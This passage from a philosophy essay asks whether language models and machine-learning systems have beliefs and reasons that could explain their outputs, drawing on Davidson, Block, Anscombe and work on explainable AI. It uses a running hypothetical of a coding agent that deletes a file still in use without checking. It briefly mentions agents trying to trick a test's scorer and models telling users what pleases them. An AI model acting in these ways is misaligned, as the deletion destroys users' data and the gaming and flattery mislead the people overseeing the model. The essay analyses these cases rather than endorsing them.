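One difficulty is that people don't believe everything they are committed to. Anyone who accepts the axioms of arithmetic is committed to all the theorems, but a theorem she has never thought of doesn't explain anything she does. Brandom replies that "belief" can mean either what a person acknowledges or what follows from it, and that acknowledged commitments are the ones that normally lead to action. But acknowledging a commitment looks a lot like being disposed to assert it and act on it, so the view relies on dispositions when it uses a belief to explain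 an action.

Being committed to p doesn't imply having an internal state with the content p, just as owing a debt doesn't. Brandom instead requires that others can hold the believer to its word. This requirement is hard for AI systems to meet. For example, it isn't clear that the PocketOS agent answered for anything when it explained itself to the company's founder.

### The lookup table

Ned Block's 1981 example challenges every theory that judges belief by behaviour. He imagined programmers listing every sensible conversation up to an hour long. Their machine finds a listed conversation that begins the same way as the current one and types the next line. Its answers would be as sensible as a person's, but Block thought that all the intelligence in them belonged to the programmers. The list would need more entries than the universe has particles, but Block's argument requires only that such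 a machine be possible in principle.

The machine is an extreme case of the patchwork agent. If someone asked it whether anything used rates.csv, and then whether deleting the file was safe, its answers would agree because the programmers had checked the conversation in advance, not because any state inside the machine carried the content of the first answer over to the second.

Representationalists can say that the machine believes nothing, and most people would agree. Ryle's account has trouble denying it beliefs, because the machine is ready to say all the right things, although it can't act on them by, for example, skating warily on thin ice. Stalnaker and Schwitzgebel can point out that their dispositions include dispositions to enter other mental states, such as drawing a conclusion and keeping it in mind, and that the machine does nothing like this. Dennett responds that the machine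 couldn't exist, and that any real system that talked so well would have to work more economically. That is true, but it doesn't fully answer Block, because a theory of what belief is should also be correct about merely possible cases.

The chess program and lookup table examples are compatible, though they seem to support opposite conclusions. Perhaps a believer's behaviour has to come from processing that takes in evidence, combines it with other information and keeps the result available, but does not require a separate state for each belief. Block concluded only that intelligence depends on how a system processes information. His example is therefore a good reason to look inside a system before attributing beliefs to it, but a much weaker reason to accept the premise that every belief is an internal state with that belief's content.

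Language models are not lookup tables. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, note that models memorise some of their training text word for word, but have limited capacity to do so and also produce text that appears nowhere in the training data. They must therefore use a more efficient method than looking up stored text, as Dennett would expect. Whether that method involves representing anything is an empirical question.

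### Do language models have states with content?

Goldstein and Levinstein collect five conditions that philosophers have placed on internal representations, and argue that language models meet all of them:

- The state carries information about the world. On Fred Dretske's definition, a state carries the information that p if, given certain background conditions, the probability of p given the state is 1. Researchers look for such information with probes, and have used them to read the locations of cities off the activations of Llama-2 models.
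- The state helps to cause the system's behaviour. After the words "I ate these", a model should find "apples" more likely than "apple". If researchers edit its representation of "these" from plural to singular and the preference reverses, the model was using that representation.
- The state takes part in something like ordinary reasoning. One model that researchers trained to do modular addition, the arithmetic of clock faces, began by memorising answers and later developed a general method that also worked on new sums.
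- The structure of the states mirrors the structure of what they represent. GPT-3, an early model that had only ever processed text, could use a few examples of north and east on a grid to identify south and west.
- The state results from a process of selection, as the eyes and brains of animals do. In a language model, training does the selecting, because it keeps the weights that improve the model's predictions.

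The paper concludes that language models have robust internal representations of the world. The case is strong for some kinds of content, such as grammatical number, locations and the board state in the game Othello. The overall case is harder to judge because the evidence for each condition comes from different models and tasks. Evidence that a single state met all five conditions would be more convincing. The evidence on reasoning is the weakest, and Goldstein and Levinstein mention models that learn "A is B" and then fail on "B is A". They also accept that the conditions can be met to different degrees, and that a robot vacuum may meet some of them to some extent.

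If a false belief is to explain an output, the internal representation must also be capable of being wrong. In Dretske's sense, no state can carry the *information* that nothing uses rates.csv, because something does use it. Millière and Buckner give the example of a frog whose neurons fire at flies and sometimes at bees. If the neurons represented whatever made them fire, they would represent "fly or bee", and that representation could never be wrong. The usual solution is that a state represents what it has the *function* of detecting, which comes from a history of selection. But a model's first phase of training selects for predicting text, and it is not obvious that states with that history have the function of tracking files, cities or anything else outside the text.

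### When is a representation a belief?

A similar worry arises even if the representations are about the world. We can learn things from an object that knows nothing. Tracks in the snow, for example, carry information about the local wildlife, but the snow doesn't know about the wildlife. This is a problem for the argument that opens *Are Language Models Rational?* (Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, 2024): models know that Paris is the capital of France, knowing implies believing, so models have beliefs.

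Representing something is also not enough to make a state a belief, because beliefs are correct only if they are true. If I believe that I am the head chef of a French restaurant and I am not, my belief is defective, even if it makes me more confident in the kitchen. Imagining the same thing would not be defective just because it is false. According to Hofweber and colleagues, the states of a model trained only to predict text are judged instead by whether they lead to the right probabilities for the next token. A false but simpler picture of the world would not be defective if it led to better predictions. Such a model may represent the world without believing anything about it.

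Most people use models that have had further training, often on human ratings of their answers. Raters can reward truthfulness, and Hofweber and colleagues argue that the model's internal states can then acquire truth as a goal and become beliefs. But raters can only reward what they think is true, so this training arguably aims at convincing people. Yet denying that models have beliefs because their training didn't reward truth itself may also rule out human beliefs. Natural selection rewarded our ancestors for surviving and reproducing, not for being right, and we don't conclude that human beliefs should be judged by reproductive success instead of truth. If truth could become a standard for beliefs that evolved this way, it is hard to see why it couldn't become one for the internal states of a model that predicts text better when it gets the facts right.

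Some agents have something close to Fodor's inner sentences. AI Wellbeing discusses agents in a simulated town called Smallville, each of which combines a language model with a text file of its memories. The software feeds relevant memories to the model, which uses them to plan the agent's day. The paper suggests that such an agent believes p when its file contains a sentence with the content p. If the coding agent kept notes and wrote "nothing uses rates.csv" in them, anyone could open the file and read a state with exactly that content. But to count as a belief, the note would also have to guide the agent's actions as a belief does, and it would not have done so if the model ignored it when issuing the delete command.

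Helton's argument may seem to exclude language models, because their weights stop changing when training ends. Goldstein and Levinstein reply that models still respond to evidence within a conversation, through their activations, so a model could have temporary beliefs even if it had no lasting ones. The agent's belief about rates.csv, which it acquired from a search, would be temporary in this sense.

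### Do their actions add up?

Nearly every theory also requires beliefs to guide action, and Goldstein and Levinstein don't settle whether language models meet this requirement. They don't think it matters that many models can only produce text, since a person who lived entirely through text could still have beliefs and desires. They also find it natural to attribute beliefs about the code to coding agents, which break a task into parts, run tests and change plans that fail.

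Against this, Goldstein and Levinstein note that users set an agent's goals, that many agents start each session without memories, and that training and instructions may leave an agent with a patchwork of tendencies instead of a coherent set of goals. The first two points seem weak as objections to the idea that agents have beliefs. An employee who tidies a storeroom because her manager told her to still has beliefs about what is in it, and a person with severe amnesia has beliefs too. The third point is more serious and is related to instability, which they consider the greatest threat. Small changes in the wording of a prompt can change what a model does, which makes it hard to see the model as pursuing one goal based on one set of beliefs.

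They suggest two possible replies. Each conversation might involve a separate agent with its own beliefs, or the varying answers might all serve one stable goal, such as pleasing the user, in which case the model would be saying things it doesn't believe. Both replies are only sketches, and the second makes a model's words much weaker evidence of its beliefs.

Representationalists face the problem too, because a state that guides behaviour under one wording but not another may not play the role of a belief. But Goldstein and Levinstein expect the question to be easier for them in the end, since researchers can inspect every number inside a model. *Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior*, by contrast, criticises the method of finding a representation, checking whether it functions like a belief, desire or intention, and labelling it accordingly. The paper holds that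 such work needs evidence from behaviour.

Interpretationists can attribute beliefs based on behaviour, without identifying a particular internal state for each one. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, consider the idea that models only pass on meaning from the human texts in their training data, as a photocopier does. A problem for this idea is a model that draws a picture out of typed characters and then invents names for its parts. No human text gave those names their meaning, so it seems that the model must have intended them to refer to something. They suggest an interpretationist solution, on which the model has beliefs and intentions if attributing them is the best way to make sense of what it does, and no particular internal state needs to correspond to each one. Goldstein and Lederman (2025) develop this approach for chatbots,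 holding that a system believes p if the best rational interpretation of its behaviour includes that belief.

Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever (2025) think that we can do without a theory of belief. As Millière and Buckner summarise their argument, people who use language models consistently say, and mean literally, that the models answer questions. We identify other people's answers in the same everyday way, so we have good initial grounds for saying that models give answers too. Answering a question makes sense only as the act of something with beliefs and intentions, so whatever justifies saying that a model answered also justifies saying that it believes things.

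The argument has the advantage of starting from something easy to observe. But people who chatted with Block's machine would also say, on the same grounds, that it answered their questions. Cappelen and Dever could respond that later evidence can override these grounds, and that we would stop describing the machine this way once we learned about the list. That is reasonable, but then their conclusion about language models holds only as long as we learn nothing about how the models work that gives us a similar reason to withdraw it.

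## Does the word "because" require the belief to be an inner cause?

A dispositionalist can say that the patchwork agent believed nothing used rates.csv, since it was disposed to act as if that were true. This doesn't settle whether it deleted the file *because* it believed this. If only something inside an agent can make it act, a belief that corresponds to nothing inside the agent could be real and still explain none of its actions.

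### Davidson's challenge

Around 1960, many philosophers denied that reasons cause actions. As *Reasons, actions, and the will* describes their view, even "Gilbert knelt because he had decided to propose to Gertrude" did not give a cause of his kneeling. They thought that a reason explains an action by showing what kind of action it is. For example, a driver's raised arm makes sense once we learn that he is signalling a turn.

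Davidson's *Essays on Actions and Events* (2001) reprints the 1963 paper that overturned this consensus. He takes a reason to consist of a favourable attitude towards actions of some kind and a belief that this action is of that kind. But a man can want to lose weight, believe that exercise will help, and yet exercise only because his friends asked him to join them. He has a reason that fits the action, but it isn't why he acts. Similarly, the driver may know that he ought to signal, yet raise his arm at the right moment in order to wave to someone. Davidson argues that when we say the man exercised *because* he wanted to lose weight and thought exercise would do it, we mean that he had this reason and that it caused him to exercise.

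We can't always find out why someone acted by asking them. Someone who poisons Charles may want both to save him pain and to get him out of the way, and Davidson points out that the poisoner can be wrong about which motive made him do it. If he can be wrong about that, there seems to be a fact about which motive it was.

Davidson rests his case on the lack of a satisfactory alternative. *Actions, Reasons, and Motivational Strength* disputes this, arguing that a causal theorist who wants to explain why someone acted on one reason rather than another has to say that the first was motivationally stronger. An opponent can then use the same notion and leave out the causes, which weakens Davidson's claim to have the only answer. But the opponent still has to explain what motivational strength is, and that is hard to do without mentioning a power to bring about actions.

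### Causes without psychological laws

A common objection to Davidson was that reasons can't cause actions, because causes require laws and no law connects reasons with actions. People who receive the same threat, for example, respond in different ways. Davidson agrees that there are no strict laws connecting reasons with actions but denies that he needs them. We can see a rock break a window without knowing any law that predicts which blows break which windows. Some law must cover the two events, but it may describe them in different terms from ours. If a hurricane reported on page 5 of Tuesday's *Times* causes a catastrophe reported on page 13 of Wednesday's *Tribune*, nobody looks for a law about events reported on those pages. Likewise, the laws that cover beliefs and actions may be neurological, chemical or physical. In later essays Davidson held that each mental event is also a physical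 event, and that strict laws apply to it only under its physical description.

Opponents also objected that beliefs can't be causes because they are states rather than events. Davidson replies that a bridge can collapse because of a structural defect, which is a state, and that coming to have a belief is an event. In the driver's case, the event is noticing his turn, which is when he signals. For the coding agent, the corresponding event would be forming the belief, when the empty search result arrived, that nothing used rates.csv.

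Davidson's argument therefore requires an event in the agent that caused the delete command and that we can correctly describe as the agent coming to believe that nothing used the file. It doesn't require a part of the agent that represents the file as unused. Davidson did more than any other philosopher to make the causal reading standard, but he was an interpretationist about belief and did not think that this reading leads to inner sentences. Even the patchwork agent might meet the requirement, because the arrival of the search result set off its delete mechanism. If the best interpretation of its behaviour is that it then came to believe that nothing used the file, the two descriptions could refer to the same event.

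Critics object that if the event caused the deletion purely through its physical properties, then its being a belief about rates.csv seems to have made no difference. This objection has led philosophers to look for a closer connection between what an agent believes and what it does.

### Causes that take the wrong route

An action can also have the right cause and still not be done for that reason. In an example Davidson takes from Daniel Bennett, a man shoots at his intended victim and misses, but the shot stampedes a herd of wild pigs, which trample the victim to death. The man's desire and belief caused the death he wanted, but it is doubtful that he killed the victim intentionally. Philosophers call this a deviant causal chain. David Armstrong proposed that the chain must roughly match the agent's plan, which in this case was to kill the victim with a bullet.

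This remedy doesn't help when the causal chain goes wrong inside the agent. In Davidson's example, a climber holding another man on a rope wants to be rid of the weight and the danger, and knows that loosening his hold would achieve this. The thought so unnerves him that his hands loosen. His desire and belief caused the movement they would have justified, but he never chose to let go. Davidson wrote that he despaired of spelling out how attitudes must cause an action for it to count as done for a reason.

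An AI system could have an internal deviant chain too. Suppose the coding agent was going to check with the developer before deleting anything. Its activations represented rates.csv as unused, which made it likely to write the words "unused file". In its training data, a delete command often came right after those words, so it wrote the command. A state with the right content caused the deletion, but we would hesitate to say that the agent deleted the file for the reason that nothing used it. So an inner cause with the content p is not enough to make a belief-citing explanation a true account of the agent's reason.

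### Explaining without causes

Elizabeth Anscombe's *Intention* (1957) gives a different way to identify the reason someone acted on. She imagines a man pumping water into a house's supply after someone has poisoned the source. If we keep asking him why, he may say that he is moving his arm to work the pump, and working the pump to fill the tank. His answers put his action in an order of means and ends. He doesn't discover this order by watching himself, and he needn't know anything about what causes his arm to move. If poisoning the people in the house isn't one of his means or ends, he isn't pumping in order to poison them, even if he knows they will die.

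Bridges (2023), in *Beyond 'Rationalism'*, similarly suggests that to give someone's reason is to identify the point her action has for her. A woman who says she drove downtown to get a haircut may have told us all we wanted to know. She hasn't explained why she drove instead of taking the train, but no explanation fills every gap in our understanding.

Both plausibly describe what we ask for when we ask for a reason. Anscombe can also meet the two-reasons challenge in ordinary cases, because the agent can usually tell us which end he was pursuing. Charles's poisoner is harder for her to explain. She allows that circumstances can count against an agent's answer, but if the poisoner sincerely but mistakenly gives the kinder of his two motives, something other than his answer has to make the other motive his reason.

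Gilbert Ryle explained actions by dispositions. On his analysis, which Davidson quotes, a man who boasts from vanity is one who boasts whenever he sees a chance to win admiration and envy. Critics have objected that someone may boast from vanity just once. Davidson replies that the analysis still depends on the kind of reason he describes, since the man must want admiration and envy and believe that boasting will win them. The two-reasons case raises a worse difficulty. Suppose the man is vain but also loves to share good news, and he tells a stranger about his promotion. Both dispositions fit what he did, and Ryle's analysis gives us no way to tell which one he was acting from.

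Julia Tanney, a more recent critic of the causal view, holds that a reason explains an action by placing it in a context that makes sense of it. On a view like hers, we decide between two reasons by learning more of the story. If the man goes on talking about his promotion long after the stranger has stopped looking pleased for him, vanity fits better. People do settle many such questions this way. But the wider story could fit both motives equally well, in which case Tanney has to say there is no fact about which of them moved him. That is defensible, since people's motives may be less definite than we assume, but it means giving up the idea Davidson relied on, that one of the reasons might have played no part in the action even though nothing in the story shows it.

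### The "dormitive virtue"

In Molière's *The Imaginary Invalid*, a would-be doctor says opium makes people sleep because it has a "dormitive virtue", which is just a power to make people sleep. If believing that a file is unused is partly being disposed to delete it, explaining the deletion by the belief may look just as empty.

Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum (2017), in *Against dispositionalism*, argue that a disposition to behave needs an event to set it off, just as a fragile glass doesn't break until something hits it. They think the natural candidate for this event is the activation of a mental representation. A dispositionalist could reply that the real cause is whatever underlies the disposition. McKitrick (1999), in *The Metaphysics of Dispositions*, calls this the causal basis, which in a fragile glass consists of the properties that make it shatter when struck. But Quilty-Dunn and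 Mandelbaum argue that no single kind of brain state corresponds to a given belief. If the causal basis of a belief is psychological instead, it will consist of representations, and dispositionalists will have conceded the dispute.

They complain that a disposition doesn't describe the mechanism that produces a person's behaviour, not that it explains nothing. Conscientiousness, for example, helps us understand why someone has no credit card debt and predict that he won't leave dirty dishes in the sink.

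Dispositionalists have a good reply to the charge of emptiness. Even the would-be doctor tells us that the opium, rather than boredom or the late hour, put the patient to sleep. Davidson notes that "it was soluble" adds something to "placing it in water caused it to dissolve", though he finds the explanation rather trivial. Explaining an action by a belief is much more informative, because no single kind of behaviour defines a belief. If Edmund keeps to the edge of the pond because he believes the ice in the middle is thin, we can also expect him to warn his friends, and to skate straight across if someone convinces him the ice is thick.

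The complaint about mechanisms is stronger. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum cite card-sorting experiments in which people who make a pile of spades and clubs are faster and make fewer mistakes than people who make a pile of "non-diamonds and non-hearts", though the piles are identical. A representationalist can explain this by the extra negations in the second group's representation of the task. A dispositionalist can say that the second group is disposed to sort more slowly, but that only restates the result. The experiments support representations as an explanation of speed and accuracy, but someone who says "she put the card in the pile because she believed it was a spade" may not be trying to explain either.

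Schwitzgebel (2023), in *Dispositionalism, Yay! Representationalism, Boo!*, argues that the demand for a mechanism also applies to representationalists. They have to say exactly which representation caused an action. An agent might seem to believe "nothing uses rates.csv", "no script in this project reads rates.csv" and "rates.csv is left over from an old version". Schwitzgebel doubts that exactly one of these, or some exact subset, must have caused the action. He objects to a commitment about the mind's design for which he sees too little evidence. In *dispositionalism vs representationalism* (2016), he says that if scientists found the structure that a person has whenever she believes that her daughter is at school, he would abandon dispositionalism that day.

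### Explaining by what makes a cause likely

Frank Jackson and Philip Pettit proposed around 1990 that something can causally explain an event without itself producing it. Suppose boiling water cracks a closed flask. A molecule breaks the glass by striking a weak point in it. But the temperature of the water also explains the crack, because at that temperature some molecule is almost certain to hit the glass hard enough to break it. Jackson and Pettit call this a program explanation, by analogy with a computer program, which ensures that certain things happen although the machine's parts physically produce them.

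A belief could explain a deletion in the same way. Given the agent's instructions, its believing that nothing used rates.csv would ensure that some process produced a delete command. We wouldn't have to know which process, and it might differ from one copy of the agent to the next. This also answers the critics who asked what difference the belief made if physical events already accounted for the action. Someone who traces the molecule that cracked the flask knows how the crack occurred, but may not realise that the flask would have cracked anyway if that molecule had missed.

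The comparison works less well for the patchwork agent. We can measure the temperature of water without cracking any flasks, but the patchwork agent's belief consists only of its separate mechanisms, one of which issues the delete commands. Saying that the belief ensured the deletion therefore mostly means that this mechanism did. We can still learn from the explanation what else the agent would have written or done, but those other dispositions played no part in the deletion.

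### Would the act have differed?

James Woodward's *Making Things Happen* (2003) develops another test for causation, the interventionist test. Roughly, one thing causes another if changing the first, without affecting the second by any other route, would change the second. The coding agent's belief that nothing used rates.csv meets this test if the agent would not have deleted the file without that belief. The test doesn't depend on what beliefs consist of, so dispositionalists can use it too.

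If the agent leaves the file alone after the developer mentions the nightly job, that looks like evidence that its belief mattered, but any message from the developer might have made it more cautious about deleting things. A better test would separately try a message that urges caution without saying what uses the file.

The simple test has a more serious problem when someone has two reasons for the same act. Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990), in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, describe Alice, who wants to send some e-mail from her office and also wants to talk to her research assistant, who will be there. Her wish to talk to him makes her go, but without it she might have gone anyway to send the e-mail. The simple test then wrongly implies that her wish to talk to him made no difference and so was not a cause. Davidson noticed a similar problem in Harry Frankfurt's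 cases, where a man acts by his own choice but other forces would have made him do the same thing without it.

One repair is to test each reason with the other removed. If Alice had had no e-mail to send, she would have gone to the office only if she wished to see her assistant, so the wish passes. But the e-mail passes the same test when we remove the wish. The test shows that either reason *could* have brought her to the office, but not which one did.

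To find that out, we have to look at the steps between the reasons and the action. Perhaps Alice was rehearsing what to say to her assistant as she put on her coat and had forgotten the e-mail. If we hold fixed that the e-mail played no part, her going does depend on her wish to talk. But this works only if the steps exist and each belongs to one reason or the other. Davidson's challenge therefore gives some reason to doubt that explanation is independent of what goes on inside.

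### Many beliefs in the same weights

Ramsey and colleagues use the example of Alice to argue that everyday psychology treats beliefs as *functionally discrete* states with content that cause behaviour and other beliefs, an assumption they call propositional modularity. For example, a man can wake from a nap having forgotten only that the car keys are in the refrigerator. In another example, a butler says he spent the night at the village hotel and returned on the morning train. Inspector Clouseau knows that the hotel is closed and that the train isn't running, and he could conclude from either fact that the butler is lying. We assume there is a fact about which belief he used, even though he had both.

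They then built a small neural network that doesn't seem to work like this. It has 16 input units that receive an encoded sentence, four hidden units and one output unit. They trained it on 16 sentences about animals, ten true ones such as "Dogs have fur" and six false ones such as "Fish have legs", until its output was above 0.9 for every true sentence and below 0.1 for every false one. It also correctly accepted "Cats have legs" and rejected "Cats have scales", neither of which was in its training set.

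A network of this shape has at most 68 connections between its layers. Each answer depends on many of their weights, and each weight affects many answers. Ramsey and colleagues say that when the network accepts "Dogs have fur", it makes no sense to ask whether its stored representation of that sentence played a causal role and its representation of "Cats have fur" did not. They also trained a second network on the same sentences plus "Fish have eggs". Many of its weights differed from the first network's, and Ramsey and colleagues could not match any particular difference to the extra sentence.

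Their conclusion is conditional, because they don't claim that human memory works like this. If it does, they argue, nothing in us matches the everyday idea of a belief, and beliefs will turn out not to exist, like caloric, the fluid that scientists once thought was heat. They also admit that a network might store sentences separately in a way that nobody has noticed, as a computer can scatter the pieces of a sentence across its memory and still erase that sentence alone. They say that discovering this would seriously undermine their argument.

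Some critics replied that the belief could be the pattern of activation that each sentence produces in the four hidden units. Ramsey and colleagues answer that beliefs last, while a network has only one pattern of activation at a time. You have probably believed for years that kangaroos are marsupials, even though you weren't thinking about it a minute ago. They also argue that the belief can't be a lasting disposition to produce the pattern, because the same weights underlie all of these dispositions and we can't separate one that was active from one that was idle.

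The answer about activations works for knowledge of kangaroos, but much less well for the coding agent's belief that rates.csv was unused. That belief came from a search result and only had to last until the agent deleted the file. A language model also computes activations for every token in its input, so it can hold many patterns at once. A pattern that represented the file as unused could therefore be a discrete cause, even if the model's general knowledge was spread across its weights. Testing whether real models have such patterns requires experiments that alter their activations.

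Others deny that everyday psychology makes any claim about how minds are built. For Bogdan (2015), it is a practice of gathering and sharing information about one another, rather than a rough first theory of how the mind works. *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture* makes the related point that if networks fail to support everyday psychology, it doesn't follow that there are no beliefs, just as it doesn't follow that there are no tables and chairs because quantum physics fails to support our belief in them. Jackson and Pettit could add that a belief can make an answer almost certain without being a separate part of the network.

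These replies are a convincing defence of beliefs, but they don't show that Alice acted on one wish and not the other. A table can exist whatever its particles turn out to be like, and Alice can believe things whatever her brain is like. But if nothing in her distinguishes the wish that moved her from the one that didn't, it isn't true that she went to see her assistant *rather than* to send her e-mail. Defenders of the higher-level view can keep "because she believed that p" in general and accept that some more exact questions about motives have no answer.

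### A second reason to delete the file

Suppose the developer had also told the coding agent to keep the project under a size limit, and the agent had noticed that rates.csv put it over. The agent would then have had two reasons to delete the file: its true belief about the size and its false belief that nothing used the file. An incident report that blames the false belief may lead the developer to give the agent a better way to check what other servers read. But if the agent deleted the file because of the size limit, that check would not have prevented the deletion.

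For Davidson, the report is true only if the agent came to believe that nothing used the file, and this caused the delete command by a normal route. Anscombe would ask whether the agent, in deleting the file, was clearing out unused files or saving space. Someone who shares Tanney's approach would read the rest of the session. If the agent also deleted unused files of a few bytes and left large ones that other programs needed, disuse makes better sense of what it did than saving space does. If rates.csv was the only file it deleted, the record may fit both reasons equally well.

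An interventionist can run the session again with the size limit lifted, and then with the limit in place but with a reference to rates.csv that the search can find. If the file survives only when both reasons are absent, each was enough without the other. To learn which reason led to the deletion in the original session, the investigator has to check whether the process that handled the size limit contributed to the command. Program explanation requires the same check, since each belief made a deletion almost certain and only the process that actually occurred could give a reason to choose between them.

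If we add a second state, for the file's size, to the single-state agent, that question has a clear answer as long as only one of the states fed into the command. The patchwork agent could also have a clear answer if one mechanism responds to empty search results and another to oversized files, though neither would have to represent anything as unused. But if a single mechanism combined the request to tidy up, the search result and the file size into one score, and issued the command when the score was high enough, we can't attribute the deletion to one reason alone. "It deleted the file because it believed that nothing used it" might still be true as part of the explanation, but adding "and not because of the size limit" would make it false.

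## Do machine learning systems have reasons that an explanation could report?

Many automated decisions come from systems that combine dozens of factors into one score. Parole boards, banks and employers use software that has learned from past cases to predict who will reoffend, repay a loan or do well in a job. Researchers in explainable AI develop methods to make these systems' outputs understandable. The resulting explanations often sound like reasons, as when a bank tells a customer that the system rejected her loan application because her income was too low.

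*Making AI Intelligible* (2024) asks whether a theory of explainable AI should build on motivating reasons or explanatory ones. If software classifies a woman named Lucie as high risk, some facts certainly explain why. Philosophers disagree about whether there is also a motivating reason, a consideration in the light of which the software classified her. We would first need to know exactly what "high risk" means in the software's output. If it is only a number above a threshold, the software may not have made a claim that it could have a reason for.

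### Beliefs as a summary of behaviour

LIME, one of the best-known methods in the field, explains one output at a time. To explain why a model labelled a photograph "wolf", it makes many copies of the photograph with different parts hidden, runs the model on each copy, and fits a much simpler model to the results. The simpler model shows which parts of the photograph raised the score for "wolf" most. "Why Should I Trust You?", the 2016 paper that introduced LIME, describes a test in which LIME highlighted the snow when applied to a model deliberately trained on photographs of wolves in snow and huskies without snow.

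Zerilli (2022), in *Explaining machine learning decisions*, reads this as an explanation by beliefs, in which the model believed that snow indicates a wolf and found snow in the image. Anyone who hears that explanation can tell that the classification is unjustified, because snow isn't a feature of wolves. Zerilli argues that such explanations are often all we need to judge whether an automated decision is justified, even if they don't describe how the system computed it.

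He argues partly by comparing machines with people. A judge can explain a lenient sentence by saying that she believed the offender was remorseful, and nobody asks to scan her brain. Her brain is at least as hard to understand in detail as a neural network, so we have no obvious reason to hold a machine that takes over her job to a stricter standard.

Belief explanations are also useful because they are short and help us predict what the system will do next. Zerilli thinks that if the factors an explanation cites let us predict the system's outputs in new cases, we have verified that those factors influenced the output it explains.

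Zerilli's main example is a neural network that uses 80 facts about a prisoner to estimate the risk of reoffending. Its "beliefs" include those facts and the generalisations it has learned from past cases. One of these might be that prisoners over 21 whose offence scores above 8 out of 10 for seriousness are high risk. Knowing a few such rules, we could predict that a well-behaved 18-year-old whose first offence scores 7 will be rated low risk. The network's "desire" is to assign risk scores, which Zerilli concedes is somewhat trivial.

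Zerilli follows Dennett's intentional stance and uses "belief" for whatever plays the same role in interpreting a machine as a belief plays in interpreting a person. He doesn't claim that machines literally have beliefs, or that the beliefs we attribute to them exist as such beneath their behaviour. So he defends "it did X because it believed Y" without supposing that there is an internal belief state. He accepts that engineers need deeper explanations to repair a malfunction. It would then matter whether they were dealing with the single-state agent or the patchwork agent.

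But successful prediction doesn't verify an explanation as well as Zerilli suggests, and one of his own examples shows why. He describes a model that predicts reoffending from criminal history and age, which are correlated with race in most datasets, but doesn't use race itself. An explanation that cited race might predict the scores accurately. Zerilli calls it somewhat misleading but still valuable, because it would reflect a real social pattern. That is fair, but the model never received anyone's race. This is Davidson's two-reasons problem again, since race and the model's actual inputs both fit the scores, but only the inputs produced them.

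Zerilli also assumes that these systems are too simple to have deceptive motives. The assumption is reasonable for a network used in parole decisions, but much less so for agents like those Greenblatt described as trying to trick a test's scorer.

*Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons* challenges the argument from parity. People who give a reason for a decision tend to regulate their later thoughts and actions to fit it. A parole officer who says she refused release because the offence was serious will feel some pressure to treat the next serious offender the same way. Her reason can therefore become a good guide to her later decisions even if it was a poor account of the first one. When LIME highlights the snow, the classifier does not change. Language models fall somewhere in between, because a reason a model writes becomes part of its input and may influence what it does for the rest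 of the session.

### Why a decision-maker might need the system's reasons

Another argument for reason explanations concerns responsibility. In *From Responsibility to Reason-Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Baum, Mantel and colleagues (2022) imagine a company whose hiring software rejects April, a Black woman, because of her race and gender. If the software decides by itself, there may be nobody to blame, because the developers may have been unable to foresee this output and may even have built the least biased system possible. Baum and colleagues therefore want a person to make the final decision in most high-stakes cases.

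People are directly responsible for an action only if they are in a position to know what they are doing, so putting a person in charge isn't enough. Someone who turns on a light and, through an unforeseeable fault, electrocutes her neighbour is not directly responsible for the electrocution. Suppose that Herbert, the company's personnel manager, follows the software's recommendation to reject April, and has good grounds to trust the software because a watchdog has accredited it. He knows that he is rejecting April, but he isn't in a position to know that he is discriminating against her.

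The problem gets worse when the software's choices differ from Herbert's. Suppose he has put April among his top three applicants because of her grades from Yale, her work experience and her knowledge of a foreign language, and the software has left her out of its top three. The software may be biased against her, or it may have detected that applicants with this combination of qualifications soon leave for better jobs. Without an explanation, Herbert can't tell which, so whatever he decides will be arbitrary. He could trust whichever has the better record, but their records may be equally good, and it is hard to establish which has picked the best applicants in the past. He could ignore the software whenever its choices differ from his, but then the company gains nothing by using it.

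Baum and colleagues think Herbert needs to know which considerations the software relied on, how much weight each had, and what role each played. To show why roles matter, they suppose that April got into Yale after her mother bribed the university. The software treats the bribe as cancelling the value of her degree and as a sign of poor moral character. Herbert, whose own moral character is poor, also thinks the degree no longer counts, but he sees the bribe as a point in April's favour because it shows that her family is rich and well connected.

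Suppose the software's only explanation is that it would have recommended April if her mother had not bribed Yale. This is a counterfactual explanation, which states what change in the facts would have changed the output. Herbert still can't tell whether the bribe cancelled a reason to hire her, was a reason against hiring her, or both. He agrees with how the software treated the degree but not with how it treated the bribe itself, so he can't work out how far to revise his own judgment.

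This account of what Herbert needs is convincing, but his need doesn't show that the software has reasons to give him. Taylor observes in *Explanation and the Right to Explanation* that the moral motives for explainable AI often require explanations that are difficult, if not impossible, to get from automated systems.

### Information that plays the part of a reason

Baum and colleagues argue that software can have motivating reasons in a functional sense. A system's motivating reason is information that plays a certain role in determining its output, even if the system is not aware of it. The information can be false. If a clerk has entered too few years of work experience for April, her supposed inexperience can be the system's reason for ranking her low. They also require an explanation to cite information that actually contributed to the recommendation. This condition is stricter than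 Zerilli's but weaker than Fodor's requirement of inner sentences.

For the coding agent, the functional account supports the more cautious explanation. The agent had the information that its search found no mention of rates.csv, and this information helped produce the delete command. The claim that nothing *used* the file is a further conclusion. To report it as the agent's reason, we would need grounds for thinking that the agent reached this conclusion and that it contributed to the deletion.

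Baum and colleagues recognise that a system's reasons may be hard to find. A system may have learned its task without anything like a decision process, much as people ride bicycles without reasoning about balance. Any decision process it does have may be spread over too many artificial neurons for us to find, or be too complicated for us to understand. They reply that people's reasons also simplify what happens in their brains. Where a system has no reasoning process, they say, we can still generate good explanations by interpreting its behaviour from outside. They suggest building a simpler system that gives roughly the same recommendations in similar cases, and to which we can properly attribute reasons. LIME already builds simpler models of this sort.

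But this suggestion is hard to reconcile with their requirement that an explanation cite what actually contributed. A simpler system can match the original's recommendations using different factors. Suppose that the simpler system rejects applicants like April for inexperience, while the original rejects them for living in certain neighbourhoods. Herbert would then compare his own reasons with those of the simpler system, and might reject April without realising that he was discriminating against her, which the explanation was supposed to prevent.

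### Taking something to be a reason

In *Explainable AI Does not Provide Reason Explanations*, Graff (2025) rejects both defences. He distinguishes two main families of views about reason explanations and argues that neither applies to explainable AI.

Some views base an agent's reasons on her causal or dispositional states. A black-box model, whose workings are too complex for people to follow, has many such states. But someone who acts for a reason also takes it to count in favour of what she does, and Graff finds it unclear how a black-box model's states could ground this attitude. Smoke sets off an alarm, for example, but we don't think the alarm regards smoke as a good reason to go off.

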